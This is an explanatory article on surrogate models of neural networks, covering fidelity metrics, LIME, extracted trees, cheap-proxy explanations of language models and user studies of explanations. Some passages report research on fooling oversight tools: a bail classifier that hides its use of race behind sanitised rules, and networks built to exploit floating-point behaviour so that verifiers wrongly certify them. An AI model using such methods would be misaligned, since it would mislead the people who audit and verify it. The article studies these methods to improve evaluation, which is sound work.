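# Surrogate models of neural networks: when high fidelity does not make them fit for a safety task

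## Surrogate models and how their quality is measured

A surrogate model is a simpler or more accessible model that people study or use in place of another one. The original, called the target network when it is a neural network, may have billions of parameters, while the surrogate may be as small as a page of if-then rules. Engineers and researchers use surrogates to explain what a network does, detect its failures and prove things about it. They usually choose a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's on some set of inputs. Some also consider its stability under small disturbances and its granularity, meaning how finely it divides up the network's behaviour.

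A surrogate can have a high fidelity score and still make a serious error. Suppose a network screens 100 messages and blocks only one, which carries malware. A surrogate that allows every message agrees with the network on 99 of the 100, for a fidelity of 99%, but it lets the malware through.

Published surrogates have a milder form of the same problem. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, fitted small surrogates to single yes-or-no decisions of an image network, such as whether a picture shows a beagle. They averaged the agreement on pictures the network accepts with the agreement on pictures it rejects, so a surrogate that rejected everything would score 50%, the same as coin-flipping. The beagle surrogate scored 99.2%, but the rejected pictures were random ones, and most random pictures look nothing like a beagle. Against pictures from the five classes nearest to "beagle"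 in the network's final layer, fidelity was 67%. The corresponding figure for school buses was 85%.

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026), a fitted model chose the same action as its network on 99.2% of held-out inputs in one task. For 95.5% of the inputs, the match was guaranteed because the winning action led the runner-up by more than twice the error in the scores. Even if the error lowered the winner's score and raised the runner-up's, their order could not change. All the disagreements were therefore among the remaining 4.5%, the close calls, where the model and network agreed only 82.6% of the time.

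### Why people use surrogates, and which kinds there are

Most widely deployed language models are closed, so users cannot examine the network itself. They send text to a company's interface and receive text back. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that, at best, the interface also returns log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of a handful of possible next words. The Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave these models out of their experiments.

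Even an open network may be too big to read. Llama-7b, a small language model by current standards, produces 131,072 internal values for every token (a word or piece of a word), according to *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models. Size also makes it harder to prove things about a network. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a naive proof has to consider both possibilities for each, so the number of cases can double with every unit.

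The surrogates in use differ a great deal:

- A linear model or decision tree imitates the network with a weighted sum or a series of yes-or-no questions, either across all inputs or only in the neighbourhood of one.
- A distilled student is a neural network, usually a smaller one, that learns to imitate the outputs of another network, its teacher.
- A state abstraction sorts a network's internal activations into groups and counts the moves between groups, as *DeepCruiser* (2018) did in order to test recurrent networks.
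- A reduced network for proof merges or drops parts of the original so that a verifier can cope with it, ideally as an over-approximation, whose proved upper limits carry over to the original.
- A replica of internal activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the numbers inside a network out of parts that people hope to interpret.
- An open language model stands in for a closed one when researchers examine the model they can open and apply the findings to the one they cannot.

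### Three tasks and their failures

What counts as a bad surrogate depends on the job.

A surrogate used for detection has to raise an alarm when the network goes wrong, and it fails when it misses a case. In one example from *LUNA*, a language model was asked whether water vapour or air is denser and wrongly answered water vapour. The state abstraction assigns a truthfulness value to each internal state the model passes through as it answers. For this answer the values averaged 0.04, low enough to flag it. If the model had reached the same answer through states with high values, the surrogate would have missed the error.

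A surrogate used for explanation fails when it gives a wrong account of what drove an output. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then generated rules that imitated it using features such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates, without mentioning race or gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the classifier's own. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way with perfect fidelity, meaning that it never disagrees with the classifier. When the permitted features carry enough information to reconstruct race, rules that never mention race can still reproduce the decisions.

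Verification fails if the network violates the proved property on even one input, which can happen even when the proof is flawless. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) examined verifiers that bound the output a network would have in full-precision arithmetic. The deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and the order and precision of its operations depend on the machine. They built networks that detect and exploit such features of their environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. It seems fair to treat the full-precision network as a very close surrogate for the deployed one.

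### Formulas for fidelity

Write $f$ for the target network, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs. When the outputs are classes, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two match:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which is the most common meaning of "fidelity".

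When the outputs are numbers, exact matches are rare and some measure of distance has to do the work. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the network's average output. A score of 1 means perfect imitation, 0 means no better than always answering with the average, and the score can be arbitrarily negative. Munoz and colleagues instead divide each error by the larger of the two outputs, average the results and subtract from 1. Mean squared error (the numerator above, divided by $n$) is also common.

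Some papers use "fidelity" to mean a loss, such as mean squared error, so lower fidelity is better. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) do this in *EXPLAINREDUCE* and remark on the paradox. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports both kinds of fidelity in the same column. A decision tree has a fidelity of 0.956 on a breast cancer dataset, where higher is better, and 2.37 on a car fuel consumption dataset, where lower is better.

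These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which inputs they were calculated on. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos study LIME, a popular way of explaining a single output. LIME makes random variations of one input, runs the network on each, gives more weight to variations closer to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. The resulting R-squared applies only to a small neighbourhood around that input, as defined by the sampling method. The share of matches on a test set likewise depends on the mix of cases in it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, reports that some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each class when one class is rare.

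### Formulas for stability and granularity

The random sampling in LIME means that two runs on the same input can give different explanations. To measure this, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos produce $R$ explanations $E_1, \dots, E_R$ of one input, each a list of weights for the input's features, and average the similarity of all pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}} \sum_{r < r'} \cos(E_r, E_{r'})$$

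The cosine is 1 when one list of weights is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when no feature has a nonzero weight in both. The score for a dataset is the average over its inputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give the range as 0 to 1, though runs that assign opposite signs to the same features would make it negative.

Other papers define stability differently. Munoz and colleagues refit the surrogate on resampled data and measure how much the sets of selected features overlap. Seppäläinen and colleagues apply the surrogate for one input to its five nearest neighbours and report the error as "instability". Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish "consistency", for repeated runs, from "continuity", for similar inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), however, uses "consistency" for changes in the network. A stability score is hard to interpret without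 knowing what changed between the runs.

Granularity is simpler to measure, mostly by counting the leaves of a decision tree, the rules in a rule set, or the states of a state abstraction. Counts are easier to compare as a compression ratio, which *LUNA* defines as the number of abstract states divided by the number of concrete states they replace. A lower ratio means more compression. A model with one state has the lowest possible ratio but, as the same paper notes, contains the least information. Counts can also include states that contain no data. The grids in that study range from 125 cells to about 577 billion, and no dataset could fill the larger ones.

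A surrogate's fidelity depends partly on its granularity. In *LIMEtree* (2020), trees with no depth limit reached perfect fidelity, as expected, since such a tree can give every data point its own leaf. However, these trees are harder to read. Sometimes the extra pieces do not improve fidelity. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that, on a selection of datasets, five simple local models could match the fidelity of a full set of 500.

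### A worked example with ten messages

Suppose a network gives each of ten messages a risk score between 0 and 1, and blocks those that score 0.5 or more. The surrogate is a decision tree with three leaves. A message without a link gets 0.1. A message with a link gets 0.9 if its wording is urgent and 0.3 if it is not. Each value is the average of the network's scores for the messages in that leaf.

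| Message | Network's score | Surrogate's score | Network's decision | Surrogate's decision | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | pass | pass | harmless |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | pass | pass | malicious |
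| 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | block | block | harmless |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | block | block | malicious |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | block | pass | malicious |

The decisions match on nine of the ten messages, so fidelity is 0.9. They differ on message 10, which has a link, calm wording and a forged sender address. The network blocks it because of the address, but the tree has no question about the address and allows the message. Among the three messages that the network blocks, agreement is therefore two out of three.

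For the scores themselves, the squared errors sum to 0.18 and the squared deviations of the network's scores from their average of 0.34 sum to 1.044, so R-squared is 1 − 0.18/1.044, or 0.83. The mean squared error is 0.018. The relative-error formula of Munoz and colleagues gives 0.68. One surrogate on one set of inputs can therefore have a "fidelity" of 0.9, 0.83, 0.68 or 0.018, depending on which paper's definition is used. The relative-error formula also weights errors oddly. It penalizes the surrogate twice as much for being off by 0.1 on message 1, which is harmless, as for its error on message 10.

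For stability, suppose an analyst rebuilds the tree three times from fresh random samples and records how much each message's score depends on the link and on the wording. The three runs agree exactly for nine of the messages, so each of those has a stability of 1. For message 10, the weights are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The pairwise cosines are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.79. Averaged over all ten messages, stability is 0.98, which looks excellent even though the explanations are unstable for message 10, the one message the surrogate gets wrong. The cosine of 0.96 also barely reflects that the first two runs disagree about which feature matters more.

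For granularity, three leaves for ten messages is a ratio of 0.3. The analyst could have chosen a coarser or a finer tree:

| Leaves | Leaves per message | Share of matching decisions | R-squared | Network's blocks that the surrogate repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |

A tree with one leaf passes every message and still matches the network's decisions on seven of the ten. A tree with ten leaves scores perfectly on every measure of fidelity, but it may be only a lookup table, so its score on these ten messages doesn't show how well it would match the network on new ones.

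### Agreement, accuracy and reasoning

Fidelity compares the surrogate only with the network and ignores the true labels in the last column of the first table. The network is right on eight of the ten messages (it passes the malicious message 7 and blocks the harmless message 8). The surrogate repeats both mistakes and adds its own on message 10, so its accuracy is 0.7, and two of its nine agreements with the network are shared errors. If message 10 had been harmless, fidelity would still be 0.9, but the surrogate would have been right on eight messages and the network on seven. A surrogate can therefore be more accurate than its network if it disagrees with the network where the network is wrong.

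When a real surrogate disagrees with its network, sometimes the surrogate is right and sometimes the network is. Munoz and colleagues fitted a three-level decision tree to a small neural network that predicts incomes from census data. The network's accuracy was 84.4%, and the tree matched its predictions for 86.5% of people. The loss of accuracy they report implies that the tree was about 82% accurate. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. If all these figures come from the same test set, the tree was right in roughly four of every ten disagreements. That is mildly reassuring to someone who only wants good predictions, but each of those cases is a network error that the tree does not reproduce, which is a problem for someone who wants to know when the network errs.

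Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as the bail classifier and its sanitised rules did. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) distinguishes external fidelity, which is whether two models make the same decisions, from internal fidelity, which is whether they reach those decisions in the same way. One way to test internal fidelity is to compute attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output) for both models and check whether the top few features match. Another is to compare the smallest changes to an input that would flip each model's decision. With closed language models, Chlenski and colleagues delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and check whether the two models' outputs shift in the same way.

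Such tests are rare in the literature on simple surrogates. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 publications that propose ways to compare a surrogate's outputs with its model's, and three that propose ways to compare their reasoning. Output comparisons are more common because matching outputs are easy to count, whereas comparing reasoning depends on an attribution method that may be wrong.

People who work with surrogates disagree about when one can stand in for a network. Some think a surrogate can be used for any purpose if its outputs match the network's on nearly all the relevant inputs. Others think it must pass a test on the task itself, by catching the failures or identifying the causes that its users want to find. The most demanding view is that a safety claim about a network requires proof that anything proven about the surrogate is also true of the network.

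## The view that close agreement is enough

Many questions about a network concern only its outputs, such as how often it blocks harmless messages or whether it treats two groups of applicants differently. If a surrogate gives the same outputs on the same inputs, these questions have the same answers for both models, however different they are inside. People who rely on fidelity conclude that they can study whichever model is easier to work with.

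For rates, the argument has an exact form. Suppose the network $f$ and the surrogate $g$ disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, and let $A(x)$ be the outputs that count as an error on input $x$. An input can add to one model's error rate and not the other's only if the two disagree on it, so

$$\left|P(f(x)\in A(x)) - P(g(x)\in A(x))\right| \le P(f(x)\ne g(x)) = \varepsilon$$

If a surrogate has 99% fidelity and wrongly blocks 5% of messages, the network wrongly blocks between 4% and 6%. This bound holds for any definition of an error, including one nobody had thought of when measuring fidelity. Testing the surrogate on one task gives no such guarantee for another task.

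Fidelity is also easy to measure. Researchers score a surrogate against the network's own outputs, so nobody has to label any data, and they can collect those outputs through a company's interface. They can also use fidelity to compare very different surrogates. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use it to compare neural decision trees with the simpler models that LIME usually fits, and they take high fidelity as a sign that an explanation is "a trustworthy representation of the model's local behavior".

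### Extracted trees and local explanations

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) treats explaining a network as an ordinary learning problem. Its algorithm, Trepan, grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answers instead of the true labels. In an ordinary tree, each split divides the training examples, so the lower branches rest on very few of them. Trepan avoids this because it can generate new inputs that would reach a given branch and run the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split.

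Fidelity also determines where the tree grows. At each step Trepan expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. It comes before a node that receives 5% of inputs and matches on half of them, which scores 0.025. The rule counts disagreements and gives none of them more weight than another.

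Craven and Shavlik compared their trees, which had at most 15 internal nodes, with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
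| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree averaged 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree 155. Imitating a good network therefore produced small, accurate trees better than learning from the data did. It is less clear whether the trees helped anyone understand the networks, because Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and ran no test with readers. Other researchers later used extracted trees to prove things about networks, which is a much more demanding use.

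A small tree cannot match a large image or language network everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, settled for agreement near one input at a time. They call this local fidelity and list it among the essential criteria for an explanation. In detail, LIME's procedure is:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
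2. Make thousands of variants by removing random selections of these parts.
3. Run the network on each variant and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls.
5. Choose a limited number of parts, say ten, and fit a linear model to them by minimising the weighted squared error.

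The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Suppose a network gives a risk score of 0.95 to a message that has a link and urgent wording. With only two parts there are just four variants:

| Variant | Network's score | Weight | Linear model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link and urgent wording | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Link only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Urgent wording only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
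| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.1 |

The best linear model starts at −0.1 and adds 0.6 for the link and 0.4 for the wording. Its weighted R-squared is 0.92, so it is a good explanation by this measure. However, the network reacts mainly to the combination, which a linear model cannot represent because it only adds separate effects. The link alone raises the network's score by 0.3, the wording alone by 0.1, and the two together by 0.85.

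Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail where the network is far from linear even near the input. As a remedy, they suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is, showing users that estimate, and using it to choose between types of surrogate.

They also checked whether the explanations were useful to people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

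### Cheap language models that explain expensive ones

LIME is expensive to run on a large language model. One explanation typically takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 prompts takes 50,000, which would cost over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, query a cheap model instead and apply the explanation to the expensive one. They expected this to work because earlier research had found that language models often behave alike on similar inputs.

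Their 12 models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences, answering multiple-choice exam questions in five school subjects, and giving short answers to factual questions. They generated explanations with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also perturbs the input and fits a weighted linear model.

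Fidelity in this study is a property of the explanation. LIME fits a simple model $g$ to the cheap language model's answers. Liu and colleagues then use $g$ to predict the expensive model's answers on perturbed versions $z$ of the prompt $x$, and count how often it is right:

$$q(x) = P_{z \sim D(x)}\left[g(z) = f(z)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the expensive model and $D(x)$ is the distribution of perturbed prompts. For comparison, they also fit $g$ to the expensive model itself, which gives what they call the oracle explanation. This explanation is imperfect too, because $g$ is so simple.

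Before using a cheap model, or proxy, they screen it. They draw prompts on which the two language models give the same answer and calculate, for each,

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{oracle}}(x_i)$$

If the oracle explanation has a fidelity of 0.88 and the proxy's has 0.81, then $d_i$ is 0.018, and the proxy meets the threshold on that prompt. After each new prompt, the procedure recomputes a 95% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$. The proxy passes once the whole interval is above zero and fails once the whole interval is below zero. It also fails if the interval still includes zero after 50 prompts.

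Even after a proxy passes, the method checks it on every prompt. If the proxy's answer differs from the expensive model's, the method discards the proxy's explanation and uses the expensive model to produce an oracle explanation.

Checking the confidence interval after every prompt gives a poor proxy repeated chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence is probably below 95%. In practice this did little harm. On average, 98.9% of passes were correct, and the proxies that passed wrongly still reached over 89% of the oracle's fidelity. The screen was more often too strict than too lenient. With LIME, it rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the proxies that were good enough.

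Liu and colleagues report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. The fidelity figure is relative to the oracle explanations, as these LIME results show for GPT-4o with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as its proxy:

| Task | Proxy explanation's fidelity | Oracle explanation's fidelity | Proxy as a share of oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
| Exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% |
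| Factual questions | 89.4% | 97.7% | 92% |

The result for exam questions depends heavily on checking each prompt. The 80.8% average over the five subjects excludes questions on which the two models disagree. Over all questions, the average is 75.3%, about 86% of the oracle's. In chemistry, the proxy's fidelity was 58.6% on all questions and 73.4% on those where the models agreed.

The comparison also somewhat favors the proxies, because the oracle's 88.0% covers all the questions, including the ones dropped for the proxy. With Kernel SHAP in chemistry, none of the eleven possible proxies scored higher than GPT-4o's own explanations before the filter, but ten did after it, probably because the remaining questions were easier to explain. The screening test doesn't have this problem, since it compares both explanations on the same prompts.

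The 90.5% saving is for GPT-4o, averaged over the tasks and both explanation methods. It accounts for the cost of screening and of falling back on the expensive model, but the published cost ratios give this figure only if the cheap models run locally for free. At online prices, the same ratios give about 87%. The savings are smaller when the target model is cheaper. For GPT-4o mini, the best paid proxy cut the cost of LIME on exam questions by a factor of 2.9, compared with 4.8 for GPT-4o.

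Liu and colleagues only partly hold the view that fidelity is enough, because they also tested the explanations on two practical tasks. The first was prompt compression. A prompt often includes worked examples, and each one costs money every time someone uses the prompt. Liu and colleagues removed the examples that Kernel SHAP rated least important, stopping before GPT-4o fell below 90% of its original performance. Across eight sets of questions, they could remove an average of 55% of the examples using proxy explanations, 60% using oracle explanations, and about 50% using each of two existing compression methods.

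By the study's measure, the proxies achieved 91.3% of the oracle's compression. But deleting examples at random already achieved 46% compression. The oracle explanations improved on random deletion by 15 points, and the proxies improved on it by nearly 10, or about two-thirds as much.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. Here the proxies did almost as well as the oracle:

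| Question set | Accuracy after random deletion | After using proxy explanations | After using oracle explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

The proxies achieved between 93% and 97% of the oracle's gain over random deletion. This is good evidence that a proxy can help repair a poisoned prompt, but weaker evidence that it identifies the harmful examples, because the measure is GPT-4o's accuracy after the deletions. A method that removed some harmless examples or missed a few harmful ones could still score well. Someone investigating an attack would want to know exactly which examples the attacker had planted.

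### What the view assumes

The bound on error rates holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure the disagreement. Liu and colleagues address this by screening each proxy again for every new task, though the screening prompts come from the same dataset as the prompts to be explained. They expect small and large models to diverge more on problems that need difficult reasoning, and their chemistry results suggest that they do. Their method should then fall back on the large model more often, provided that the divergence shows up in the answers.

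The view also assumes that errors are equally harmless wherever they fall. A 1% disagreement is small next to a 5% error rate, but if a surrogate with 99% fidelity lets through one malicious message in every thousand messages, the network's own rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.1%. That range is nearly useless, and rare failures are often the ones that matter most for safety. A screening test that averages over prompts has a similar weakness, because a proxy can pass it with excellent explanations for most prompts and misleading ones for a few.

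Finally, the task has to depend on outputs alone. LIME's explanations depend only on outputs, but these include the outputs for thousands of perturbed prompts as well as the original. Two models can agree on every complete prompt and disagree when a sentence is removed. Chlenski and colleagues found that models often give the same answer for different reasons. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a proxy's usefulness for attribution did not rise steadily with its agreement with the target.

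A defender of fidelity can reply that the models should also have to agree on the perturbed prompts, since those are relevant inputs too. That seems right if the explanation is only about how outputs respond to changes in the input. But fidelity then becomes harder to establish, because agreement on ordinary test questions is no longer enough. The reply also leaves out questions about a network's internal workings.

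## The view that a surrogate must be tested on its task

Suppose a fraud analyst at an online shop sees a risk score for a payment, along with a surrogate's explanation of the score. The explanation may match the network closely and still leave out the fact the analyst needs, or make it hard to find among five others. A fidelity score can't detect either problem, because it is computed without reference to the question or the person who has to answer it. Some researchers therefore insist on testing a surrogate by counting how often its users get the right answer with it and without it.

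Researchers usually sort evaluations of explanations into three kinds, following a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

- A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a property of the explanation, such as its fidelity or stability.
- A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as guessing what a model will answer.
- An application-grounded evaluation gives the real task to the people who normally do it.

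Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use functionally grounded evaluation, which can score fidelity exactly. They call evaluations with people expensive and subjective, but accept that such evaluations measure whether explanations are useful.

Even tests with real users can fail to show whether explanations help. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, give the example of five anaesthetists who judged which surgical patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and its explanations than on their own. But nobody tested them with the model and no explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

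### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow, so most of them compare only a few explanation methods, often just the popular ones. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a way to screen the candidates first. They train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to take the user's place:

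1. Choose a question about the network that has a known answer.
2. Build a dataset in which each example contains exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and label it with the right answer.
3. Train the agent on some of the examples and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat with other explanations, and with none, and compare the agents' accuracy.

If a well-trained agent can't answer the question from an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer, and people are unlikely to find it there either.

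Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual reasoning, the user says whether the output would rise if one feature increased. In the data-bug task, the user says whether the model's training data contained a particular error. To create the error, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38, which could teach a model to associate being exactly 38 with a high income.

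Besides LIME, the explanations were Anchors, which gives rules under which a prediction stays the same; SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features; and a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The human results on forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two questions, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who practised on 15 examples and then answered 15 more.

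| Question | Information given | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
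| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents' figures are for the largest amount of data tried, but the counterfactual agent already reached 92.9% with LIME after four training examples.

LIME was by far the best explanation for counterfactual reasoning and nearly useless for finding the bug, while SHAP was the reverse. The counterfactual result makes sense because LIME's coefficients estimate which way the output moves when a feature increases. A positive SHAP value means the feature's present value pushed the output up, but increasing the feature further might still lower it. A quality score that ignores the task would rank LIME and SHAP the same way for both questions, at least on the same model and data, so it would be wrong about one of them.

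The agents predicted large differences between people's results well but small ones badly. With SHAP, the counterfactual agent did slightly better than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse. People always scored far below the agents, even when the explanation contained everything they needed. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look only at statistically significant gaps between agents, and to use the simulations to plan human studies, not replace them. They still recommend choosing candidates that score well on faithfulness and stability.

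### The fraud-review experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their own test with a large online merchant and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2024. The merchant's model scores each payment's risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most payments below 500 and declines most above 617, and human analysts review those in between. An analyst can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

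Three professional analysts, the only ones available for this work, judged 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the transaction details, and in the second they also saw the model's risk score. Three more conditions added an explanation of the score from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, showing the six most influential features in green or red. The last two added placebos, either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

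The main measure was "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. Amarasinghe and colleagues set its weights from data and conversations with the analysts. Approving a legitimate $100 payment is worth $400, because the customer may return. Blocking it loses $80 of that on average, since many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. If $B$ is the total value of the legitimate payments blocked, $F$ the value of the frauds approved and $L$ the value of all legitimate payments, then

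$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8B + 3F}{4L}$$

The second measure was time, with ten minutes added for each escalation.

| Condition | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s | 5.9% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s | 3.2% |
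| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s | 1.6% |

The risk score saved 28 seconds per decision, about 22 of them through fewer escalations. None of the explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate, and TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. The analysts still chose "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. They rated the placebo explanations much lower than the real ones, so they could tell good information from bad, but their decisions were about as good with either.

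Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. Only about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be about 85% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in any condition in the table. If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, which is also higher than in any condition. The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although neither differed significantly from the result with the risk score alone.

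An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), with the same merchant and analysts, had concluded that explanations significantly improved accuracy. It used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, gave analysts no option to escalate, counted all errors equally and tested only 200 or 300 transactions per condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to these simplifications. Counting all errors equally can't be the whole reason, because explanations didn't significantly improve plain accuracy in the new experiment either. Because the studies differ in so many ways, it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

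The new result is also weaker evidence against explanations than it may look. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to detect a modest change in how many the analysts caught. The conditions came in a fixed order with the placebos last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts is stronger, because the effect remained after adjusting for the analyst and transaction value.

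### Do faithfulness scores predict human performance?

An easier way to defend computed scores would be to show that they correlate with how much explanations help people. Several studies have looked for this correlation, mostly using heatmaps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to a network. Not all heatmaps come from surrogate models, but researchers score them for faithfulness in much the same way.

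Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. For two heatmap methods, the correlation between how well a heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object and how often users judged correctly ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Users were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, probably because they could see the object themselves. However, a match with a hand-drawn box is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful heatmap will highlight the background and score badly.

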